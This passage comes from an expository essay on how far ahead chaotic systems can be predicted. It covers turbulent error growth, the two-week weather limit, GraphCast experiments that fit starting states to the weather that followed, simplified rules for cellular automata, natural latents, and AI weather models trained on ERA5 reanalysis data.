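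Suppose the largest swirls are 1,000 km across and turn over in a day. Swirls half as wide take 0.63 days, those half as wide again take 0.40 days, and so on. An error that starts in the very smallest swirls has to work its way up through every size, but the total time is only

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

| Size of the swirls in which the error starts | Days until it has spoiled the forecast of the largest swirls |
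|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1.00 |
| 125 km | 2.28 |
| 1 km | 2.69 |
| 1 m | 2.70 |

Observing every swirl down to a metre across, instead of a kilometre, would extend this forecast by 24 minutes. Each further thousandfold improvement would add less than the one before, and the horizon would never exceed 2.7 days, whereas in pinball each such improvement adds another four bounces.

The figure of 2.7 days is rough because it assumes that errors spread to swirls twice as wide at each step. If they spread to swirls eight times as wide, the sum would be 1.3 days. Lilly's argument shows only that the horizon is finite and roughly as long as the largest swirls take to turn over. The argument also depends on small swirls turning over faster than large ones. If swirls of every size took a day, the sum would grow without limit and the original formula would hold again.

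Meteorologists have disagreed about whether the atmosphere meets this condition. Rotunno and Snyder, in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, report that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy across swirl sizes that belongs to a different kind of turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for two-dimensional flow, finding that interactions among many swirls can make the large-scale motion *more* predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were already in the largest features. In such cases the forecast may fail before any error has had time to spread from the smallest scales.

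### Growth rates that depend on the size of the error

Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, dealt with both kinds of system by letting the exponent depend on the size of the error. In the version that Valadão and colleagues use, a researcher starts many pairs of runs and records the average time τ(δ) that an error of size δ takes to grow by some modest factor r, such as 2. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent is then

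λ(δ) = (ln r)/τ(δ)

An agent finds its horizon by adding up the time the error spends at each size on its way from δ₀ to Δ:

T ≈ ∫ dδ / [δ λ(δ)], taken from δ₀ to Δ

If λ(δ) is the same at every size, the integral reduces to (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). In turbulence, λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², so an error half as large grows four times as fast. The integral is then proportional to Δ² − δ₀², which stays finite even when δ₀ is zero.

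Better instruments extend predictions much more with a constant exponent than under the turbulent rule. If an agent's starting error is a tenth of what it can tolerate, halving that error lets it predict 30% further ahead in the first case, but less than 1% further in the second.

In a real fluid, this pattern ends at the smallest scales. Viscosity smooths out the smallest swirls, and errors smaller than theirs grow at a constant rate again. In theory, an observer with nearly perfect instruments could therefore still extend the horizon. But Valadão and colleagues' estimates for the atmosphere imply that gaining one more turnover of the largest swirls would require dividing the starting error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the error became that small, the random motion of molecules would produce larger errors than the ones the observer was trying to remove.

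### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known horizon is the two-week limit on weather forecasts. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, though many people credit Lorenz. In one of the first realistic computer models of the global atmosphere, errors doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. For example, if forecasters knew today's temperatures to within 1 °C and a forecast wrong by 7 °C was worthless, the horizon formula would give 14 days.

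The panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". But in one set of its own experiments, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the error the researchers had introduced. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks", and warned that he couldn't rigorously defend some of his assumptions. Joseph Smagorinsky, another pioneer of weather modelling, thought the limit was at least three weeks.

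Lorenz also tried to measure error growth without a model. He searched past weather records for analogues, which are pairs of days with similar weather, treated the difference between the two days as an error, and measured how fast it grew over the days that followed. The records were too short to contain any very close pairs, so he had to extrapolate to small errors, which he estimated would double in under three days. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both are reasonable extrapolations from limited evidence, not laws of physics.

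Later estimates are mostly a little longer, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists several. One group calculated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations fine enough to represent storm clouds directly, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The average of an ensemble, in which many random errors cancel out, can keep some skill for about 23 days.

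### Skill at thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim then asked whether *any* starting state would let a model forecast the weather accurately for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. Their ordinary forecasts began from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. They used 732 start times, two for each day of 2020.

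For each start time, the researchers ran GraphCast forward and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would have changed the total error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times. They first fitted only the first two days, then added three days at a time, up to 14. For 61 of the start times they went on to 32 days. Longer forecasts needed finer adjustments, so they had to store each number with more digits.

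The adjusted starting conditions cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. In the 61 longer runs, forecasts on day 15 were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts on day 5. Vonich and Hakim also measured the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions. For the broad pressure pattern about five kilometres up, the correlation stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33 days.

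The adjustments were small. At a height of about 1.5 km, they typically changed the temperature by a third of a degree, which is no more than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. This makes physical sense, because balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

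Vonich and Hakim see this as evidence against the two-week limit. GraphCast's grid points were about 100 km apart, so it could not represent small swirls. If errors at those scales always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state on such a grid should have produced a good forecast for longer. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

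Another possible explanation is that the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults, since the researchers chose each starting state using the weather it was supposed to predict. To check, they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. Its forecasts improved most on day 4, by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could accept only part of the adjusted information. But much of GraphCast's improvement evidently came from offsetting its own faults rather than from a better description of the atmosphere.

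Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made the doubt more serious. They adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting states, again using knowledge of the weather that followed. On 36 dates in 2017, this reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved too, the reduction in error fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. They now write that this work "raises uncertainty" about reading the 30-day result as a longer natural limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that models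 like GraphCast also lack the rapid growth of small errors that physics-based models show.

The 33-day figure needs particular care because the fitting used the first 32 of those days. The forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days are a better test, and they stayed more accurate than ordinary forecasts until about day 30. But because they were fitted to those two weeks of weather, their error at day 14 was unusually small, and the old limit would allow roughly two more weeks of useful forecasting from there.

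Vonich and Hakim have shown that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states close to the best available estimate. A forecaster could use this only by finding such a state before the month began. The average adjustment to the estimate, which forecasters could apply in advance, reduces errors by only 1–2%. The rest of the adjustment is specific to each start time, and the adjustments needed for temperature and wind change almost completely within a few days.

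In pinball, too, it is easier to work out where a ball started than to predict where it will go. Someone who films a ball for 12 bounces can work out where it started to within about the width of an atom, because each bounce rules out four fifths of the remaining possible starting positions. The film doesn't help the player predict the path of the next ball.

### Mistakes in estimating a horizon

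The easiest mistake is to use one exponent for every quantity. In a box of argon at room temperature, an error in the positions and speeds of the atoms grows by a factor of 2.7 in less than a ten-billionth of a second. Yet anyone can predict that the box, if sealed and insulated, will be at the same temperature in an hour. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that the largest exponent usually belongs to the fastest process in a system, while large features change more slowly. Aurell and colleagues note that weather forecasts for temperate regions work for about ten days, although nobody can say how the wind will blow at a street corner a moment from now. They advise asking for "predictability of what feature against what perturbation". A fruit grower should therefore measure how fast errors grow in forecasts of the night's lowest temperature, because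 she uses that temperature to decide whether to spray.

An exponent can also reflect a model's grid more than the system itself. Budanur and Kantz (2022) found in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* that in simulated fluids the exponent keeps rising as the grid gets finer, because a finer grid includes smaller and faster swirls. Someone who put the exponent from a very fine simulation into the horizon formula might conclude that the large-scale flow was almost unpredictable, even though the finer simulation may forecast that flow better.

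Comparing two runs of a model has a different weakness, because it tests the model only against itself. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasting, writes the growth rate of real forecast errors as λ + δλ, where δλ is the effect of the model's own faults. Suppose the difference between two runs doubles every two days, but the difference between the model and the real weather doubles every day and a half. A horizon estimated at 14 days from the two runs would then really be ten and a half. A model's faults can also make errors grow too slowly. If a machine-learning model smooths out the weather, two of its runs may stay close together for a long time even if both are wrong.

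Even a correct Lyapunov exponent is an average rate of error growth. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) points out that the exponent's definition assumes infinitely small errors and infinitely long times, and no forecaster has either. Over a few days, errors may grow much faster from one starting state than from another, so a forecaster with the same instruments and model can predict further ahead in some weeks than in others. Growth also slows once an error approaches the size of the system's ordinary variation, so a forecaster who assumes that it stays exponential will underestimate how far ahead the system can be predicted.

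An agent can still plan for times beyond the horizon. By definition, it still has the long-run frequencies, which are enough to prepare for a cold January. Some slow features also have longer horizons. Lorenz later wrote that parts of the weather are predictable more than a month ahead, and his main example was El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. A farmer in a region that El Niño usually makes dry can choose a hardier crop months in advance, without knowing on which days it will rain.

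## Finding a simpler description that still predicts

A farmer who plans around El Niño ignores almost everything about the weather, yet she can forecast months further ahead than anyone can forecast a particular storm. But ignoring details doesn't always help. A grower deciding whether to spray tonight would gain nothing from a forecast of the year's average temperature. An agent looking for a simpler description needs a way to tell which details it can leave out.

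### The closure test

A digital clock shows the hour and the minutes. A man who writes down only the minutes can keep predicting them forever, since 58 always leads to 59 and 59 always leads to 00. If he writes down only the hour, he can't predict what the hour will be one minute later. At 14:20 the answer is 14 and at 14:59 it is 15, but he has written down 14 in both cases.

Keeping only the minutes of a clock's time is a closed coarse-graining, which means an agent can predict the simplified states from earlier ones alone. Keeping only the hour isn't closed when each step lasts a minute, but it becomes closed if the agent looks at the clock once an hour, because then hour 14 is always followed by hour 15.

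Suppose f is the detailed rule, P is the coarse-graining and F is a proposed simple rule. The coarse-graining is closed over T steps if, for every detailed state x,

P(fᵀ(x)) = F(P(x))

On the left, the agent runs the detailed rule for T steps and then simplifies the result. On the right, it simplifies first and then runs the simple rule once. If the two answers always agree, they also agree after any number of rounds, so an agent that wants only the simplified states never has to run the detailed rule. A coarse-graining fails if even one pair of detailed states, such as 14:20 and 14:59, looks the same when simplified but leads to different simplified states.

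A description can pass this test and still be useless. The minutes alone won't tell anyone whether a shop is open.

### Rule 128

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld applied the test to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change colour together, step by step, according to one local rule. Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional example. The simpler "elementary" automata consist of a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules, conventionally numbered 0 to 255.

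Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A run of 20 black cells with white on either side loses one cell at each end each step, shrinking to 18 and then to 16.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, simplify rule 128 by grouping the cells in pairs. A pair counts as black only if both its cells are black. An example shows that the pairs can be predicted from the pairs alone. Six neighbouring cells, numbered 1 to 6, form three pairs. After two steps, cell 3 is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black at the start, and cell 4 is black only if cells 2 to 6 were. The middle pair is therefore black only if all six cells were black, meaning that all three pairs were black. The pairs thus follow rule 128 themselves, and each step for the pairs covers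 two steps for the cells.

If the pairs line up with the run of 20 black cells, the run becomes ten black pairs. One step of the simple rule leaves eight pairs, which matches the 16 cells that the detailed rule leaves after two steps. The simple version has half as many cells and takes half as many steps, so it needs a quarter of the updates.

A different way of simplifying the same pairs fails. Suppose a pair counts as black if it contains *any* black cell. Three all-black pairs then look the same as three pairs with one black cell each. But two steps later the middle pair is black in the first case and white in the second, so no rule for the simplified pairs can give the right answer for both.

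### Wolfram's claim of irreducibility

For many automata, the only known way to find the pattern after a million steps is to calculate all million steps. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their exact outcome much faster than running them.

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Those in class 1 settle into a steady state, and those in class 2 produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 patterns look random. In class 4, small structures travel across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. From computer experiments, Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this explains why physicists have such trouble with complex systems.

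Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. Chaos defeats forecasters because their measurements are slightly wrong, but a forecaster can know the starting row of an automaton exactly, since every cell is simply black or white. She may still have to calculate every step, and if the process runs as fast as her computer, her answer will arrive too late to be a forecast. (An agent predicting its own calculations may face the same difficulty.)

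An irreducible process may have an easy shortcut to a simplified version of its state even if it has no shortcut to the exact state. Physicists usually want much less precision than the exact state would give them. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that the case for giving up on solvable equations and just running simulations assumes that a prediction must be infinitely precise.

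### Searching for simpler rules

To find out how often such shortcuts exist, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to simplify all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and calculated what N steps would do to the middle block of every possible group of three. Then they looked for ways to sort the block patterns into fewer colours, rejecting any in which groups with the same colours led to middle blocks of different colours.

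There are 14 ways to sort the patterns of a two-cell block into two colours, 254 for three cells and 65,534 for four, leaving out the two that give every pattern the same colour. The researchers tried all of these. Blocks of five cells would have given more than four billion possibilities for each rule, so they also used a second method. They picked two patterns and treated them as the same. If two groups of blocks then looked alike but led to different results, they treated those results as the same too, and continued until no conflicts remained. The attempt failed if all the patterns ended up merged. Repeating this from every possible pair is certain to find a closed coarse-graining for a given block size if one exists.

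Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white. They didn't know whether these rules have no simpler version or whether finding one would take more computing power, but they suspected the latter.

Some of the simplifications would be useful to an agent. Rule 184 is a model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. In the resulting rule, one car moves from a pair to the next over two steps if the first pair has a car and the next isn't full. An agent could use this rule to predict where traffic jams will grow or clear without knowing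 which cell of a pair any car is in.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if an agent groups the cells in threes and counts a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. The agent can then predict exactly how large black areas shrink, even though it knows nothing about the complicated pattern around them. Changing a discarded detail can affect more and more distant parts of that pattern, but it never changes the simplified prediction.

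Other simplifications of rule 146 leave out only details that soon stop mattering. A block of six cells has 64 possible patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld found two pairs of patterns whose differences die out after a few steps, so they could reduce the 64 to 62 without losing anything about the long-term behaviour. This saves very little, so to get a much simpler description, an agent usually has to discard details that still affect the system but don't affect the features it wants to predict.

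Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried to explain why simplification succeeds so often. The table for a block of four cells has 4,096 entries and takes 16,384 bits, but the original eight-bit rule determines every entry. A table generated from so little information has many regularities, and each one may make it possible to merge patterns. With blocks of two cells and two colours, about a third of the elementary rules could be simplified, compared with about one in 16 million random rules with the same number of block patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured that almost every automaton has a simpler version at a large enough scale. Their experiments support this, but they did not prove it.

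### Rules that can carry out any computation

Rule 110 is the hardest test of Israeli and Goldenfeld's reply, because it is universal. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. This makes some questions about its long-term behaviour undecidable, meaning no method can answer them correctly for every starting row. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that had been proved irreducible.

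Neither of the two simplifications helps much. The one for blocks of six cells reduces the number of patterns only from 64 to 63, and the one for blocks of 12 removes about 28% of the patterns. An agent using either description would save some work at each step but would still have to calculate every step.

The other simplification makes prediction trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so it can appear only in the starting row. An agent that divides each row into blocks of five and records only whether each block has this pattern can predict that no block will have it in any later row. This prediction is always right but seems useless.

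A better example is a 14-colour automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate every other automaton. Their rule doesn't cover some cases, and in those Israeli and Goldenfeld let the cell keep its colour. They then grouped the cells in pairs and found a four-colour description in which nothing ever changes. It records three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. An agent that only needed to avoid those structures could plan its route without calculating anything else.

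Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an artificial case in which each cell has two layers, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible because the first layer is, but anyone who cares only about the second layer can predict it easily. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out useful predictions, but we can't tell from these examples how often an irreducible process in nature has a simple part that someone would want to predict. We can't tell from the total of 240 rules either, because it includes trivial simplifications like the one for rule 110.

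Wolfram pointed out that many irreducible systems contain "pockets of reducibility", so he and his critics disagree less about the facts than about their importance. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complicated a physical system is. That seems right for someone who wants to know how jams form, but a closed coarse-graining doesn't help someone who needs the exact pattern, because it predicts something else.

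Closure doesn't guarantee that the simple rule is easy to run, either. If blocks of ten cells follow an irreducible rule, predicting a million steps of the original still takes a hundred thousand steps of the simple rule. This tenfold reduction may be enough to get an answer in time, but the work still grows in proportion to how far ahead the agent looks.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Researchers can search for closed coarse-grainings of automata by trying every possibility. Nobody can do this for a gas or an ocean, but in many physical systems chaos makes most of the details irrelevant.

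On a billiard table without friction, where the balls lose no energy when they collide, every collision multiplies a small error in a ball's direction. If the balls are 6 cm across and about 60 cm apart, the error grows roughly tenfold each time, and soon the player can't predict where any of the balls will be.

But collisions don't change the total energy. If the player's estimate of the energy is wrong by 1% now, it will still be wrong by 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. With these three quantities, she can still make some useful predictions. For many small balls, the average force on each metre of cushion is the total energy divided by the area of the table. If the balls have 10 joules between them and the table covers two square metres, the average force is 5 newtons per metre, wherever the balls are. In a gas, the corresponding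 quantity is the pressure.

The details of the starting state still determine where every ball goes, but after many collisions a ball's position depends on decimal places of the starting angles far beyond those anyone measured. From the decimal places she did measure, the player can predict almost nothing about the later positions. She can still predict the energy, because errors in the energy don't grow.

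Chaos alone doesn't guarantee that a short description will be enough. A system with a trillion variables could have a billion quantities that never change, which would be too many to be much help. Physicists can describe a gas in equilibrium with about three numbers, but that depends on the properties of gases. An agent facing an unfamiliar system has to find out how many numbers it needs.

The idea applies to distance as well as time. *Public Static*, an essay on abstraction by Wentworth, suggests that a good summary of one part of a system keeps whatever is relevant to distant parts, since noise in between wipes out the rest. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor don't affect what appears on the screen, as long as they represent the right numbers. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can likewise treat each distant star as a single point with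 a mass, a position and a momentum.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines this idea precisely. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations. For example, a model can use a die's bias to explain the results of many rolls. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent variable Λ is "natural" for them if it meets two conditions.

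The first condition, mediation, is that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, learning more about one part tells it nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition, redundancy, is that an agent could work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two regions of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once an agent knows the temperature, learning the exact motions of the molecules in one region barely helps it predict those in the other.

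The two parts can also be the same system at different times. Suppose X₁ is the billiard table now and X₂ is the table after a million collisions, with the number of balls and the size of the table fixed. The energy is then approximately a natural latent. It includes everything that the player's measurements now can tell her about the later state (mediation), and she can work it out from those measurements (redundancy). A natural latent may also change over time, provided the change is predictable, because the method for working out Λ can differ between X₁ and X₂.

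This is a stricter requirement than closure. The black blocks in rule 146 are closed, but the discarded cells still affect the later pattern, so the blocks leave out some information in the present row that an agent could use to predict the future row.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem explains why different agents might arrive at the same simplifications. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's variable is natural, then it must be a function of Bob's, so Bob could calculate it from his own. Anything that X₁ and X₂ each reveal must be part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable accounts for all of that. For example, if Alice's variable is temperature, Bob might keep track of the average energy of a molecule instead, or of many other things as well, but he can still work out the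 temperature.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If Alice's variable meets the mediation condition and she wants a guarantee that Bob can calculate it whatever model he uses, her variable must be natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

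Real quantities meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same again. The two results usually agree. If she knows all the flips in the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the first result averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave her with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

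Wentworth and Lorell hope to use the theorem to find concepts that people and AI systems can both understand. The theorem applies only if the agents already make the same predictions about the two parts and a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that some systems don't have even an approximate one.

A looser version of the definition allows Λ to include irrelevant noise, such as a coin toss result written after a temperature reading. This version is easier to test for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued that whenever a noisy summary nearly meets the conditions, some noise-free summary does too. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in a result that the proof relied on. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version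 of that result using a different measure of error, and a new proof of the main claim followed in August 2026. The mistake did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses the stricter definition.

### When the discarded details still matter

Most useful simplifications are not quite closed. Suppose a woman predicts the air temperature in her house after turning off the heating, but ignores the temperature of the walls. All temperatures here are in degrees above the outdoor temperature. Each hour, the air's new temperature is 0.5 times its old temperature plus 0.4 times the walls' old temperature. The walls' new temperature is 0.8 times their old temperature plus 0.1 times the air's old temperature.

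If the air and walls are both at 10 degrees, the air will be at 9 degrees an hour later. If the air is at 10 degrees but the walls are at zero, because a fan heater ran for only a few minutes, the air will fall to 5 degrees in the same time. The air temperature alone therefore fails the closure test.

She could buy a thermometer for the walls, or she could use her past readings of the air. If the air has been warm for hours, the walls have probably warmed up too. Her best forecast gives a weight of 0.5 to the latest reading, 0.04 to the one an hour earlier, and then 20% less for each hour further back. The older readings serve as a memory that accounts for the effect of the walls, so she doesn't have to measure them.

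She can't work out from her readings how warm the walls were when she started. To her, the effect of this unknown temperature looks like random noise. If her guess is wrong by 10 degrees, her first forecast will be wrong by 4 degrees. After ten more hourly readings, the same mistake will shift her forecast for the following hour by only about 0.4 degrees.

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed that discarded details return as noise and memory in a very wide range of systems. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, gives a version of Zwanzig's equation for probability distributions over the states of a physical system. Let r(t) be the part of the distribution that an agent keeps at time t, and let d(0) be the part that it discards at the start. With simplified notation, the equation is

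dr/dt = N(t) d(0) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) r(t − s) ds

The first term is the noise, which comes from details the agent didn't know at the start. The second is the memory, which adds up the effects of all the earlier states r(t − s). K(s) determines how much the state a time s ago still matters. The equation is exact, so the agent has saved no work yet. It has only moved the effects of the discarded details into two terms that it can try to ignore.

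Robertson explains when an agent can do so. The noise term disappears if the discarded part of the distribution is zero at the start. The memory term becomes simple if K(s) shrinks to almost nothing before r changes much, because the agent can then replace all the recent states with the present one. The result is a closed equation for r. Physicists have used this method to derive equations for radioactive decay, for diffusion and for how thin gases settle into equilibrium.

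In the house, the memory lasts for hours because the walls cool slowly. If the walls were thin metal sheets that reached the air's temperature within a minute, one reading of the air temperature would be enough. A simplification therefore works best when the details it leaves out change much faster than the quantities it keeps. When the two change at similar speeds, an agent can keep a record of past readings or add another quantity to its description. It may also be able to learn corrections from data, as builders of machine-learning weather models do for the effects of features too small for their grids.

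Whether a simpler description predicts well also depends on the starting state. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads out until the water looks evenly blue, and a simple equation for the average concentration predicts this well. But if someone could reverse the motion of every molecule exactly, the ink would gather back into a drop. The water still looks evenly blue right after the reversal, so the equation, which leaves out the molecules' exact motions, wrongly predicts that it will stay that way. This isn't a problem for a real glass of water, because such precisely arranged motions almost never arise by themselves.

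### How much depends on the observer

Robertson quotes the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead, who called coarse-graining one of the "most deceitful artifices" he had come across in the subject. A common complaint is that coarse-graining describes the observer rather than the world. Pressure, for instance, seems important because people care about tyres and boilers, but an agent that cared only about the position of one molecule might have no use for it.

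Suppose such an agent measures a box of gas as precisely as real instruments allow, and wants to know where the molecule will be in an hour. By then, chaos will have made almost everything it measured irrelevant. It will still know the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, but these imply only that the molecule could be anywhere in the box. This usual summary of the gas is useless for the agent's unusual goal, but no better one is available.

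An agent can base its predictions only on what its instruments can detect. A thermal camera reveals patterns that human eyes miss, and so allows new simplifications. The agent's goals also affect which of the available quantities are worth tracking. Agents that pursue many different goals have reason to build more instruments and track more quantities. Their descriptions may therefore become more alike over time, but nobody has shown how similar they would become.

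Robertson argues that the complaint is really about a bad justification for coarse-graining, that human measurements are imprecise. Her own justification is that the quantities an agent keeps can follow a rule that doesn't involve the discarded details. The agent chooses which quantities to keep, but whether they follow such a rule depends on the system. For example, an agent that records only the hour can't predict from it whether the hour will change in the next minute.

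Israeli and Goldenfeld take a similar view. The automata they studied often had several closed coarse-grainings. Observers could choose among these depending on what interested them, but the automaton determined which ones were available.

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) gives the observer a larger role. A scientist first decides what to predict and how much each future moment matters. She then judges each simplified description by how accurately it predicts, how much computation it needs and how hard it is to measure the starting state. If she wants to know where a flock of birds is going, for example, she can predict the flock's centre and ignore the individual birds. The description doesn't have to be closed (able to determine its own future from its current state alone), so she might accept one with small errors if it needs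 much less computation.

These positions are compatible if closure and usefulness are separate questions. The merchant choosing between sea and road needed her model to distinguish the two quays only if a customer was waiting at one of them. Her goals affected which distinctions she needed, but not how the tides behaved.

### Chaos with more than one regime

The billiard player could rely on long-run averages because those averages stayed the same. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes chaotic systems whose averages are less reliable. In a non-stationary system, the averages change unpredictably. A multistable system has several possible long-run patterns of behaviour, and which one it follows depends on how it starts. Heninger and Johnson argue that the statistics of such systems may be as hard to predict as their exact states.

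Their main example is the brain. Someone simulating a brain on a computer would hope to replace each neuron with a simple model with only a few variables. Heninger and Johnson argue that if a neuron behaves chaotically, especially in one of these two ways, no simple model will be good enough. The simulation would then have to include the neuron's proteins, and if the proteins also amplified small errors, it might have to include their atoms.

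Some multistable systems can have a simple model. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider a chaotic system with two patterns of long-run behaviour, and suggest a description that records only which pattern the system is following. If the system never switches patterns, this description is closed, and an agent that can recognise the pattern can use the right averages for it. If the system switches occasionally, the description can still work, provided the chance of a switch depends only on the present pattern. The agent can then predict how often switches will happen, but not when.

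Heninger and Johnson's argument is stronger when the switches depend on details too small to measure and their frequency keeps changing. Adding a label for the current pattern would then not be enough, because the agent couldn't predict the label or even assign it reliable probabilities. Individual neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Heninger and Johnson describe it as at least partly unsolved whether neurons' small errors spread through the whole brain or die out at some scale in between.

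## Learning a simplified model from data and checking what it misses

An agent can get a simpler description of a system by fitting a rule to records of how the system has behaved, instead of working one out by hand. AI weather models work this way. They are a good test case because they leave out most of what happens in the atmosphere, yet often forecast better than models that solve the equations of physics.

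### What the training data leaves out

Researchers usually train an AI weather model on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The model is a neural network that learns to predict the weather a fixed time ahead, typically 6 to 24 hours, from the weather at a given moment. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input, so a model with a 24-hour step makes a ten-day forecast in ten steps.

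The network can learn only from what the records contain. Pangu-Weather represents the atmosphere as temperature, humidity, wind and pressure patterns at 13 levels, plus four quantities near the surface. It has no variables for cloud or rain. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model with a grid of about 31 km, which is too coarse to show most individual thunderstorms. A 24-hour step also leaves out everything that happens between one day's snapshot and the next.

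This coarse-graining fails the closure test because the missing storms affect the large-scale weather. An estimate from the 1990s also gave reason to expect failure, since it held that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that 40 years are enough partly because of what the coarse-graining leaves out.

### Eight slow variables and 256 fast ones

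They tested this idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that imitates an atmosphere with large and small features. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, form a ring. Each has 32 fast variables of its own, which change about ten times as quickly. With the usual settings, each slow variable follows the rule

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of its 32 fast variables)

The first term is the influence of the variable's neighbours, the second acts like friction, and the 20 is a steady push. The fast variables affect a slow one only through their sum, so a network that has learned the usual value of this sum can predict the slow variables fairly well without tracking the fast ones.

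By convention, one unit of time in this system stands for five days of weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations for ten million steps of 36 minutes each, which gave them perfect records. They then gave some networks all 264 variables and others only the eight slow ones. The networks' time steps were 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours.

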